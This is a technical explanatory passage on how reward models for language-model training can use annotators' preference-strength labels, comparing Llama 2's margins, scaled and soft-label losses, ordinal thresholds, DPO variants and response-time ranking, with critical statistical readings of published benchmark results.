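Under the ordinary loss, disagreement between annotators is the main limit on the gap between reward scores. In the earlier invented example, where the true difference is 1 and the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, this disagreement leads a reward model trained without margins to the correct gap. The table shows what happens if "much better" gets a margin and "slightly better" gets none.

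| Margin for "much better" | Gap the model learns | Agreement that gap would predict | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 73% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 95% | 73% |

In the last row, the reward gap has tripled even though the annotators haven't changed. So a developer who trains with margins can no longer rely on the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward gap into the share of people who would prefer each response.

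### The link to the Rao-Kupper model

If every pair had the same margin *m*, the probability inside the loss, σ(reward gap − *m*), would equal the chance of a win in the Rao-Kupper model of ties, where *m* is the smallest difference a judge can perceive. Chen and colleagues derive the same gradient weight as this loss, σ(*m* − reward gap), for wins in their Rao-Kupper version of DPO.

We can use this to judge how large Meta's numbers are. In the Rao-Kupper model, judges call two equally good responses a tie 46% of the time if the threshold is 1, and 91% of the time if it is 3. Few developers would assume that people are as poor at telling responses apart as a threshold of 3 implies, and the models of ties described earlier used thresholds between 0.5 and 1.6.

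The Rao-Kupper model also needs the ties. Training on a tied pair brings its two scores closer together, which offsets the extra separation from the wins. If the true gap is 1 and the threshold is 1, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 12% and 38% of comparisons are ties. Training on all three outcomes recovers the gap of 1. Discarding the ties and training on the wins with no margin gives a gap of 1.4, and adding a margin of 1 raises it to 2.2. A margin taken from this model therefore exaggerates the gap unless the training data also includes ties, and Llama 2's training data had none.

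### Why different margins break the likelihood

Meta's margin also changes with the label, which takes the loss further from any model of how annotators answer. In a likelihood, the probabilities of all the possible answers must add up to 1. For two equally good responses, the large margins give σ(−3) = 0.05 for "A significantly better", 0.12 for "A better", 0.27 for "A slightly better" and 0.50 for "A negligibly better". The four answers in favour of B get the same values, so the total is 1.87.

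*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) proves that if random noise is added to both scores, in a form that reproduces the Bradley-Terry model, σ(reward gap − *m*) is the chance that the difference between the noisy scores is greater than *m*. If we treat each margin as a threshold, each of these numbers is the chance that the annotator gives that rating or a higher one. The number for "slightly better" therefore also includes the cases in which the annotator would have said "better" or "significantly better", and because of these overlaps the numbers add up to more than 1.

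The chance of "slightly better" and nothing stronger is

σ(reward gap − 1) − σ(reward gap − 2),

if the thresholds are at 0, 1, 2 and 3. This has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and using it as the loss gives a very different result for a "slightly better" pair:

| Reward gap | Loss with Llama 2's margin of 1 | Loss from the exact chance of "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 1.90 |
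| 1.5 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.53 |

The second loss is lowest at a gap of 1.5, so training with it keeps the scores of two responses close together when the preference is slight. Afsharrad and colleagues criticise Llama 2's margins because they aren't based on a model of this kind. They add that developers must choose the margins by hand, and must do so again whenever they change the levels of the scale.

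One reasonable defence is that a training loss doesn't have to be a likelihood. Amini and colleagues note that subtracting a positive offset is equivalent to an older method called softmax-margin, which penalises worse mistakes more heavily. On this view, 3, 2, 1 and 0 are the penalties for misjudging each kind of pair. That fits Touvron and colleagues' view that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the assistant. But the defence doesn't explain why the largest penalty should be 3 rather than 1, and anyone who adopts it can't also claim that the resulting gaps measure how much better one response is.

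A margin can also be part of a proper likelihood. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* describes its correction for forced guesses as a variant of Llama 2's margin. The correction depends on the gap between the reward model's two scores, not on a strength label, and it changes sign when the model has the order wrong. The probabilities of A and B winning therefore still add up to 1. At the paper's best setting, the correction is at most about 0.95, which is close to the highest value in Meta's small-margin set and less than a third of the highest value in its large-margin set.

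### The gain in accuracy

Touvron and colleagues compared three versions of the helpfulness reward model on the same held-out comparisons. The table gives each version's accuracy.

| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
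| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Compared with a reward model trained without a margin, one trained with the small margin gets five more of every 1,000 comparisons right, and one trained with the large margin gets four more. On "significantly better" pairs, the gains are 13 and 16 per 1,000. Touvron and colleagues conclude that margins help on clearly different responses, and larger margins help more, but that the large margin makes the model worse on similar ones.

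The first conclusion fits the way the loss works, since it concentrates training on the strongest labels. Whether differences this small are real depends on the size of the test set. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so if all 14 batches contributed 1,000 helpfulness comparisons, there were 14,000. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* pairs, as Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), is

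standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

An accuracy of 62.5% on 14,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.41 percentage points. If two models were tested on separate sets of that size, the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.58 points, which is larger than the gain from the margin.

However, the three models shared a test set, which makes the comparison more precise. If a set happens to contain many hard pairs, it lowers every model's accuracy. What counts is how often one model is right and the other wrong, and the published accuracies don't reveal this. A few possibilities show how much it matters:

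| Pairs on which only one of the two models is right | Standard error of the difference | Size of a 0.5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 points | 2.6 standard errors |
| 10% | 0.27 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| 20% | 0.38 points | 1.3 standard errors |

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the standard error of the difference in accuracy is usually about the same as that of one model's accuracy, which would be 0.41 points here. The error can be smaller when two models are very similar, as these probably were, since Touvron and colleagues changed only the loss.

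The gain on "significantly better" pairs is larger, but fewer pairs have that label. The accuracies imply that at most about a third of the pairs, or roughly 4,600, had it, because a larger share would have raised the overall figure above 62.5%. With that many pairs, the standard error by Wang's rule would be 0.6 points, and the large margin's gain of 1.6 points would be fairly convincing. If only 15% had the label, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the gain would be much less convincing.

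The evidence that the large margin harms similar pairs is weaker. With that margin, accuracy on the weakest label was 0.2 points lower than with no margin. By the same rule, the standard error would be about 0.4 points even if every pair in the test set had that label. The overall difference of 0.1 points between the small and large margins also means very little.

These estimates leave out two other sources of error. Training the same reward model again with a different random seed would give a slightly different accuracy, but Touvron and colleagues report only one figure for each version. The test pairs may also be related, for example if several came from the same conversation or annotator. Miller shows that accounting for related questions can triple the standard error, using the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage.

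Still, accuracy on the three stronger labels rises from no margin to small and from small to large, as we would expect, and chance alone wouldn't often produce that pattern. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also offers some support. It found that adding a continuous margin, based on an estimate of preference strength, to all the data improved its reward model. I think margins probably gave Llama 2 a small real improvement on clear preferences.

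### Did the strength labels produce the gain?

Even if the improvement is real, the strength labels may not have caused it. Touvron and colleagues compared margins that varied with the label against no margin, but they didn't test a constant margin or margins shuffled at random among the pairs. A constant margin also keeps pairs contributing to training for longer, without strength labels. On data without ties, Guo and colleagues' constant margin of 0.5 changed accuracy by about as much as Meta's margins did, though not always for the better.

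Meta introduced margins to make the gap between two scores reflect the strength of the preference, but the test measured accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher. Tripling every score would leave the numbers in the table unchanged. A more direct test would compare models trained with and without margins on how much larger their gaps were for "significantly better" pairs than for "slightly better" ones. Touvron and colleagues did find that their reward scores rose with people's ratings of individual responses, but that analysis didn't compare different margins.

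Meta later dropped the margin for Llama 3, having seen diminishing improvements from it.

### The split in reward scores

Touvron and colleagues also plotted the scores each version gave the test responses. With margins, the scores moved towards the extremes and formed two clusters, and the large margin made the split more pronounced.

A likely explanation is that the model must produce wide gaps between many pairs of responses while giving each response a single score. Giving good responses high scores and bad ones low scores is an easy way to do this. A mediocre response with a middle score would be too close both to the responses that clearly beat it and to those it clearly beats.

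How much the split matters depends on the training method. Up to the fourth version of its assistant, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. This method uses only the order of the scores, so the clusters make no difference as long as the best response still comes first.

Meta then added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses the size of the rewards. Touvron and colleagues warn that such algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards, and suggest more work on calibrating the rewards. Before running PPO, they rescaled the final reward scores to make training more stable and balance them against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

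Rescaling can correct scores that are too spread out overall, but it can't undo a split between clusters of scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that PPO and similar algorithms work with the normalised difference between a reward and a baseline. Suppose one reward model gives four responses to a prompt evenly spaced scores, and another gives them clustered scores. Subtracting each set's average and dividing by its standard deviation leaves the first set evenly spaced and the second clustered.

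| Response | Even scores | After normalising | Clustered scores | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 1.34 | 5.0 | 1.04 |
| Second | 2 | 0.45 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Third | 1 | −0.45 | 0.2 | −0.96 |
| Worst | 0 | −1.34 | 0.0 | −1.04 |

Both models rank the responses identically, but the best response leads the second-best by 0.89 under the first model and by only 0.08 under the second. Training on the second model's clustered scores would reward those two responses almost equally, so an assistant would learn to avoid bad responses but get little help in telling a good one from a very good one.

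If a reward model's small distinctions are mostly noise, ignoring them could make training more reliable. *Discretizing Reward Models* deliberately clusters the scores of finished reward models to correct them, and this improved the average of its two new measures, specificity and discriminative ability, for every reward model tested. Llama 2's clusters, by contrast, were a side effect of the loss function.

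*Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tries to stop the gaps from growing in the first place by setting a maximum gap for each comparison, based on the lengths of the two responses and how similar they are. This upper limit, which Llama 2's loss lacks, is meant to control the scale of the scores during reinforcement learning.

Touvron and colleagues argue that, everything else being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better assistant, but margins change the distribution of rewards as well as improving accuracy. Their comparison covers only the reward models. To find out whether margins improve the assistant, they would also need to train one assistant with each reward model and ask people which gives better responses.

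## What other training losses use strength?

Developers can use strength labels to multiply the loss or to set a target probability below 1, instead of setting a margin. They can also learn the thresholds between adjacent answers on the scale from the data. Learned thresholds have the best results on average so far, but the ranking of the methods changes with the model and the benchmark.

### The same pair under each loss

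Suppose annotators labelled a pair "much better", the strongest of NVIDIA's three levels, and the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, and Llama 2's largest margin, 3, would raise it to 2.13.

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss for their HelpSteer2-Preference data:

scaled loss = −*m* × log σ(reward gap),

where *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For this pair it is 3 × 0.31 = 0.94. As they point out, this is like sampling the pair more often, so a "much better" pair counts as three copies of a "slightly better" one.

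A soft label sets a target probability *p* that the preferred response is really better:

loss = −*p* log σ(reward gap) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−reward gap).

For ties the target was 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues credit Apple's 2024 report on its language models with extending the idea to preference strength, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for four levels. With a target of 0.95, the loss for this pair is 0.95 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 1.31 = 0.36. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and training reduces any larger gap. With a target of 0.65, the loss is lowest at a gap of only 0.62, so a soft label can keep the gap small for a weak preference, which a margin can't do.

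Ordinal regression gives each level its own interval of reward gaps. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the exact chance of the annotator's label, as in the earlier alternative to Llama 2's margins, but it learns the thresholds from the data. Suppose they are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on one side of zero and at −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 on the other, with "equal" in the middle. Then

P("much better") = σ(gap − 2.5),

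which is 18% at a gap of 1 and gives a loss of 1.70. The strongest level has a lower bound but no upper one, so for this pair the ordinal loss is identical to a margin loss with a margin of 2.5. The two methods differ only on the weaker labels, which have an upper bound as well.

The sizes of these losses aren't comparable with each other, but we can compare how hard each one pushes the two scores apart:

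| Loss for a "much better" pair | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Ordinal, top threshold at 2.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

At a gap of 1, the gradient of the scaled loss is almost as large as that of the margin loss. By a gap of 3, the scaled loss has lost most of its gradient, while the margin loss still has more than half of its own.

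### What each loss does to the gap when annotators disagree

In the invented example used earlier, where response A is truly better by 1, a margin of 3 for "much better" tripled the gap that the reward model learned. The other losses distort the gap less or not at all:

| Loss | Values for "much" and "slightly" | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 1.0 |
| Scaled | 3 and 1 | 1.2 |
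| Margin | 3 and 0 | 3.0 |
| Soft label | 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Ordinal | Learned | 1.0 |

The scaled loss slightly exaggerates the gap because it gives extra weight to strong answers, which favour A more heavily than weak ones do. Soft labels shrink the gap because they count the same doubt twice. Disagreement among annotators already reduces the gap, and a target below 1 reduces it further.

Ordinal regression gets the gap right here because the example follows its assumptions. The example also shows how a model can learn a threshold from data. Since 73% of answers favour A, the gap must be 1. Half of all answers are "A much better", so σ(1 − threshold) must equal 50%, which means the threshold is also 1.

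### From Agresti's thresholds to a reward model's

Agresti's *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (1992) described two kinds of model for comparisons with graded answers. One is the threshold model used throughout this discussion. The other, which Cattelan notes is simpler to interpret, compares the chance of each answer with that of the next answer on the scale. With three answers, the threshold model becomes Rao and Kupper's model of ties, and the second model becomes Davidson's.

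Cattelan fits a threshold model, using a normal curve instead of the logistic one, to the choices of 303 students in Vienna. The students compared six European universities in pairs as places to spend a semester, and could report no preference. The fitted threshold is 0.153, which means that a student would report no preference between two equally attractive universities about 12% of the time. London's worth is 0.43 higher than Paris's, so the model predicts that 61% of students prefer London, and 186 of the 303 (61%) did.

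Afsharrad and colleagues brought the threshold model to reward training in March 2026 and call their method the first principled framework for training reward models on graded preferences. Agresti had applied essentially the same statistical model to paired comparisons in 1992, but the 2026 paper cites McCullagh's 1980 paper on ordinal regression instead.

When a model learns the thresholds and the scores together, it can lower the loss by scaling both up, which isn't possible with fixed margins. Suppose a "slightly better" pair has a gap of 1 and its interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The model gives that label a 24% chance. Multiplying every score and threshold by 10 puts a gap of 10 between bounds of 5 and 15, which raises the chance to 99% and cuts the loss to almost zero, but the model ranks responses exactly as before. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls in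 the correct interval, the loss can approach zero this way without ever reaching a minimum. They therefore penalize the squares of the thresholds, which kept growing in training runs without the penalty.

They tested three versions of the method. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds for both responses, so three levels need three numbers. The asymmetric version learns six, in case annotators treat the first and second responses differently. The third, the all-threshold loss, adds up a penalty for each of the six thresholds, based on which side of it the gap should fall. For the "much better" pair above, these penalties total 3.46.

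### Scaled loss against margin on a 70-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, once each with the plain, margin and scaled losses. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the average accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

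| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| A model already trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The rating model scored 93.0 before it was trained on comparisons. Further training with the plain loss lowered its score slightly, the margin loss left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss improved it. Extrapolating the scaled-loss model's weight changes beyond the end of training raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

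Wang and colleagues think the scaled loss did best because it makes the most effective use of strength. They also point out that, unlike a margin, it doesn't assume the reward gap should be at least as large as the number attached to the label. In their conference slides, they call the scaled loss the optimal version of Bradley-Terry training.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from one training run per loss. An accuracy of about 92% on 2,985 prompts has a standard error of roughly half a point. If the difference between two models has about the same standard error, as Wang (2025) found it usually does, the scaled loss's lead of 1.2 points is a little over two standard errors. Luck in the choice of test prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but this calculation doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

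The comparison may also have put the margin loss at a disadvantage. It used margins of 1, 2 and 3, which match Llama 2's larger set, although Meta had found that its smaller set did about as well overall. With smaller margins, the two losses might have produced closer results.

The overall scores also hide larger changes within the categories:

| Loss, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
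|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The margin loss scored about four points higher than the plain loss on safety and three lower on reasoning, so the two were level overall. The scaled loss scored highest only on hard chat, where both responses are decent and one is better. We might have expected extra weight on "much better" pairs to help with obvious differences instead.

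Like Meta's accuracy figures, these results don't show whether the reward gaps are better. The final model's scores on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and Wang and colleagues warn that a score from such a model means little unless it is compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

### Learned thresholds on three smaller models

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the margin, scaled and soft-label losses with their ordinal ones on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on HelpSteer2 and, separately, on HelpSteer3, then tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark of reward model accuracy. Each cell in the table below gives the RewardBench score, then the RM-Bench score. "Ordinal" is the symmetric version.

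| Model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 |
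| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 |
| Average | 75.4 / 62.8 | 76.8 / 62.0 | 73.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 63.8 |

The ordinal loss has the highest score of the four in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and the best average on both benchmarks. But with Mistral trained on HelpSteer3, the scaled loss does best on RewardBench and the margin loss does best on RM-Bench. Soft labels have the lowest averages but score highest on RewardBench with Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2.

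The asymmetric version has only three more parameters than the symmetric version, in a model with billions, yet it averages 75.1 on RewardBench instead of 78.5. For Zephyr trained on HelpSteer3, it scores 68.5 instead of 76.4. It does worse in 10 of 12 comparisons, so part of the drop is probably real. But a gap of nearly eight points from such a small change suggests that scores can move a lot for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. I therefore doubt that leads of one or two points between losses mean much, especially since every run used the same random seed.

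The losses may also have been applied to different pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues list 8,677 training pairs for HelpSteer2, 1,911 more than Wang and colleagues used, because Afsharrad and colleagues kept ties, the pairs whose labels averaged to zero. The ordinal loss has an interval for ties and trains the model to score the two responses similarly. The multipliers given for the scaled loss are 3, 2 and 1, with none for zero. Some of the ordinal loss's advantage could therefore come from training on ties, which also helped some earlier methods.

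The benchmark tables leave out the plain loss, which appears only in a separate analysis of Llama trained on HelpSteer2. In that analysis, the model trained with the plain loss made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the model trained with the ordinal loss made 282. Afsharrad and colleagues emphasize the size of the errors more than their number. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinal model.

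Fewer confident mistakes would be valuable in reinforcement learning. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, which makes its errors smaller too. To show that its mistakes were less confident, the researchers would need to divide each error by the typical gap between that model's scores.

### Can the model predict the strength label?

A model with thresholds can predict both the direction of the annotators' preference and the label they chose. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs with seven possible levels, including "equal", the symmetric model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

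For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues trained models with the other losses, froze them, and fitted thresholds to their gaps afterwards.

| Method | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, thresholds learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin, thresholds added afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds added afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scaled, thresholds added afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |
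| Always answering "equal" | 21.4% | About 55% |

The last row is a calculation from NVIDIA's figures. Of the 448 pairs, 352 had a non-zero label, so always answering "equal" would be right for the other 96. Across the whole dataset, about 55% of labels are "equal" or "slightly better".

The ordinal model scores 29.7% against the simple rule's 21.4%, which is a useful lead but less impressive than 29.7% against 16.1%. The other three models do worse than the rule, which suggests a problem with how the thresholds were fitted. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted them on the same pairs used to train the reward models. A model usually puts wider gaps between the responses in pairs it has already seen, so thresholds that suit those gaps can fail on new pairs. The margin model's average error rose from 1.0 levels on the training pairs to 2.2 on the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs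 would be a fairer test of whether they have to be learned jointly.

The symmetric model did better on HelpSteer3, predicting about 55% of validation labels exactly and 85% within one level. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs and, according to NVIDIA's figures, more strong labels in most of it. Either difference could make the labels easier to predict.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

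Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels before training Llama on them with the symmetric loss. In one test they moved labels one level up or down at random, and in the other they replaced labels with random ones.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench after one-level shifts | RewardBench after random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
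| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label one level up or down, with equal probability, did no harm. The researchers think this is because the learned thresholds absorb systematic errors in how annotators use the scale. But these shifts added no systematic error for the thresholds to absorb.

A simpler explanation is that a one-level shift never reverses a preference, whereas random replacement often does. A shift can turn "slightly better" only into "equal" or "better". If this explanation is right, accuracy on RewardBench depends mostly on the direction of the preference and hardly at all on telling neighbouring levels apart, so differences in annotators' thresholds should matter little. The shifts did preserve a rough sense of strength, since "much better" could fall only to "better", so the test doesn't show that strength is useless.

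The scores after one-level shifts vary by almost four points in no particular order. This range is larger than the differences between the average RewardBench scores for the ordinal, scaled and margin losses.

### Using human strength labels in DPO

Every loss above also works in DPO, which calculates the reward gap by comparing the model being trained with a frozen copy of the starting model. Afsharrad and colleagues write out an ordinal version of DPO but leave testing it to later work.

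Wang and colleagues tested the plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO on Llama 3.1 70B. On Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a baseline, the three scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with an uncertainty of about three points. The model had scored 55.7 before this training. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, the scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. They conclude that scaled DPO performs best, but differences this small don't support a ranking. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model, which they had trained with the scaled loss, reached 85.0 on Arena Hard and 57.6 on AlpacaEval, so the choice of training method mattered far more than how DPO used strength.

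In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues combined margins with their idea that judgements are noisier for some prompts than for others. They divide by a learned number *q* for each prompt, and they tried two places to put it:

loss = −log σ((gap − margin) / *q*), or

loss = −log σ(gap / *q* − margin).

For the "much better" pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the choice makes a large difference:

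| *q* | Subtract the margin, then divide | Divide, then subtract the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.02 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 2.58 |

When the subtraction comes first, the gap needed to clear the margin is always 3, and a larger *q* reduces the penalty for a shortfall. When the division comes first, the required gap is 3 × *q*, so a larger *q* means a larger gap is needed on the prompts where it is hardest to achieve.

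### Learning a noise level for each prompt

Most prompts in the HelpSteer data have only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to estimate *q* for each prompt separately. Khorasani and colleagues pool information across prompts instead:

1. They split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models using DPO with fixed margins. Each pilot skips one group.
2. Each pilot supplies reward gaps for the group it skipped.
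3. A small network learns to predict *q* from the prompt. If the pilot's gap exceeds the margin, the loss favours a smaller *q*, and if it falls short, a larger one. The value must stay between 0.5 and 2, and its geometric mean over the training prompts is 1.
4. They freeze the network and train the final model.

In an earlier attempt, they learned *q* and the final model together. Most pairs had gaps below their margins, and a larger *q* reduced the loss on all of those pairs. Nearly every value of *q* rose towards the upper limit of 2, which made *q* useless for distinguishing prompts.

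The researchers avoid interpreting *q* as the noise in people's judgements. They prove that margins can determine *q* only if they are inconsistent with giving each response a single number. Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 fit all three margins, and *q* could be anything. If A beats C by only 1, no such numbers exist, and the model's scores for the three comparisons determine *q*. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data meet this condition, and none in HelpSteer2 do.

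They also trained the network directly on how much annotators disagreed, but its predictions for new prompts had a correlation of just 0.015 with the actual disagreement. In the final method, *q* may reflect the pilots' mistakes as much as the annotators'.

DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, so length affects the gap between the two responses' scores. The final version of the method, ULNM-DPO-WR, subtracts the margin first and also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens.

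### How much of the gain comes from strength?

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. They then used a separate reward model, Skywork, to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives win rates on 800 prompts, with an uncertainty of about ±3.5 percentage points.

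| Method | Uses strength labels | Win rate, 1B | Win rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Amini and colleagues' offset, 0.75 per level | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| Soft labels (MMPO) | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Margins with learned *q*, subtracting first | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margins with learned *q* and length normalisation | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |
| SimPO: length normalisation, one margin for all pairs | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |

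Human strength labels helped little on their own. Fixed margins made no clear difference to the smaller model and gave the larger one a modest gain. Soft labels did worse than ordinary DPO on the larger model, perhaps because their targets were badly spaced. The formula gave "slightly better" a target of 90%, "better" 98.8% and "much better" 99.9%, so it hardly distinguished the top two levels.

The full method's gains are much larger, and they also appeared on AlpacaEval with a different judge, GPT-4.1. After an adjustment for length, the 8B model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.7% for fixed margins. On HelpSteer2, the smaller model's win rate against DPO was 64.7%, but SimPO's was 63.0% on the same 224 prompts, and that difference is too small to tell which method is better.

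Khorasani and colleagues isolated the effect of *q* by training the 8B model again with *q* fixed at 1, keeping the margins and the length normalisation. Its win rate against DPO on the 800 prompts fell from 65.3% to 56.6%. The version with a learned *q* won 57.7% of the time against the version with a fixed *q*. This is good evidence that learning *q* helps, at least with this training seed. Learning *q* requires training five pilot models first.

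No run isolates the effect of the strength labels. The closest comparison is between the version with *q* fixed at 1, which uses strength, and SimPO, which doesn't. SimPO did slightly better on the 800 prompts (58.9% against 56.6%) and worse on AlpacaEval (15.3% against 17.8%). The two also differ in other ways, including that SimPO doesn't compare the model with its starting version. Training a model with the full method but the same margin for every pair would show how much the labels contribute.

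### Where the results conflict

All of these comparisons use NVIDIA's HelpSteer labels, so none tests a loss on Meta's four levels or Anthropic's eight buttons. The ordinal model describes one person's noisy answer, but NVIDIA's labels are filtered averages, which don't follow the same formula. The learned thresholds therefore reflect NVIDIA's processing as well as its annotators, and might be quite different for raw labels.

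The results differ most clearly on whether scaling beats a margin. Scaling won both of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, scaling won five times out of six on RewardBench, but the margin won four times out of six on RM-Bench. The margin's one win on RewardBench, by 4.5 points, came from Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the setting closest to Wang and colleagues' experiment. The smaller model or the different treatment of ties could explain this reversal, but with one run per setting, it may be chance. Repeating that one setting with several random seeds would test this and take little compute.

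## Can strength be inferred without asking for it?

Developers can estimate the strength of a preference from how long the annotator took, how many other annotators agreed, or an AI model's assessment of the two responses. In tests on human data, using annotator agreement improved the reward model, but using annotation time did not. However, the researchers calculated agreement partly from annotators' answers to a strength question.

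### Ranking comparisons by speed

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A big difference between the options supplies evidence quickly. Kaufmann and colleagues designed their method, ResponseRank, to use signals like this, which an annotation website can record at almost no cost. It works in four steps:

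1. Group the comparisons so that speed means roughly the same thing within each group, for example by annotator.
2. Rank each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of 0 at the bottom of the ranking.
4. Train the reward model to produce gaps in the same order.

For two comparisons, the model gives the ranking this probability:

P(ranking) = e^(gap₁) / (e^(gap₁) + e^(gap₂) + 1) × e^(gap₂) / (e^(gap₂) + 1),

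where gap₁ belongs to the faster comparison. The 1s stand for the imaginary comparison, since e^0 = 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. With only one comparison in the group, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose the reward model gives one comparison a gap of 2 and another a gap of 1. The loss is 0.72 if the annotator was faster on the comparison with the gap of 2, and 1.53 if the annotator was faster on the one with the gap of 1. The plain loss would total 0.44 in both cases. If both gaps are 3, training raises the gap for the comparison the annotator judged faster and lowers the gap for the slower one. Training with Llama 2's margins never lowers the gap for a weak preference in this way.

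### Why compare response times only within groups?

One annotator might take 10 seconds over an easy choice and 20 over a hard one, while a slower annotator takes 40 and 80. If we ranked all four response times together, the slower annotator's easy choice would look like a weaker preference than the faster annotator's hard one. Ranking each person's choices separately avoids this. Because we use only the order of the times, we also don't have to work out how many seconds correspond to a given difference in quality, and one long break can't distort the result much.

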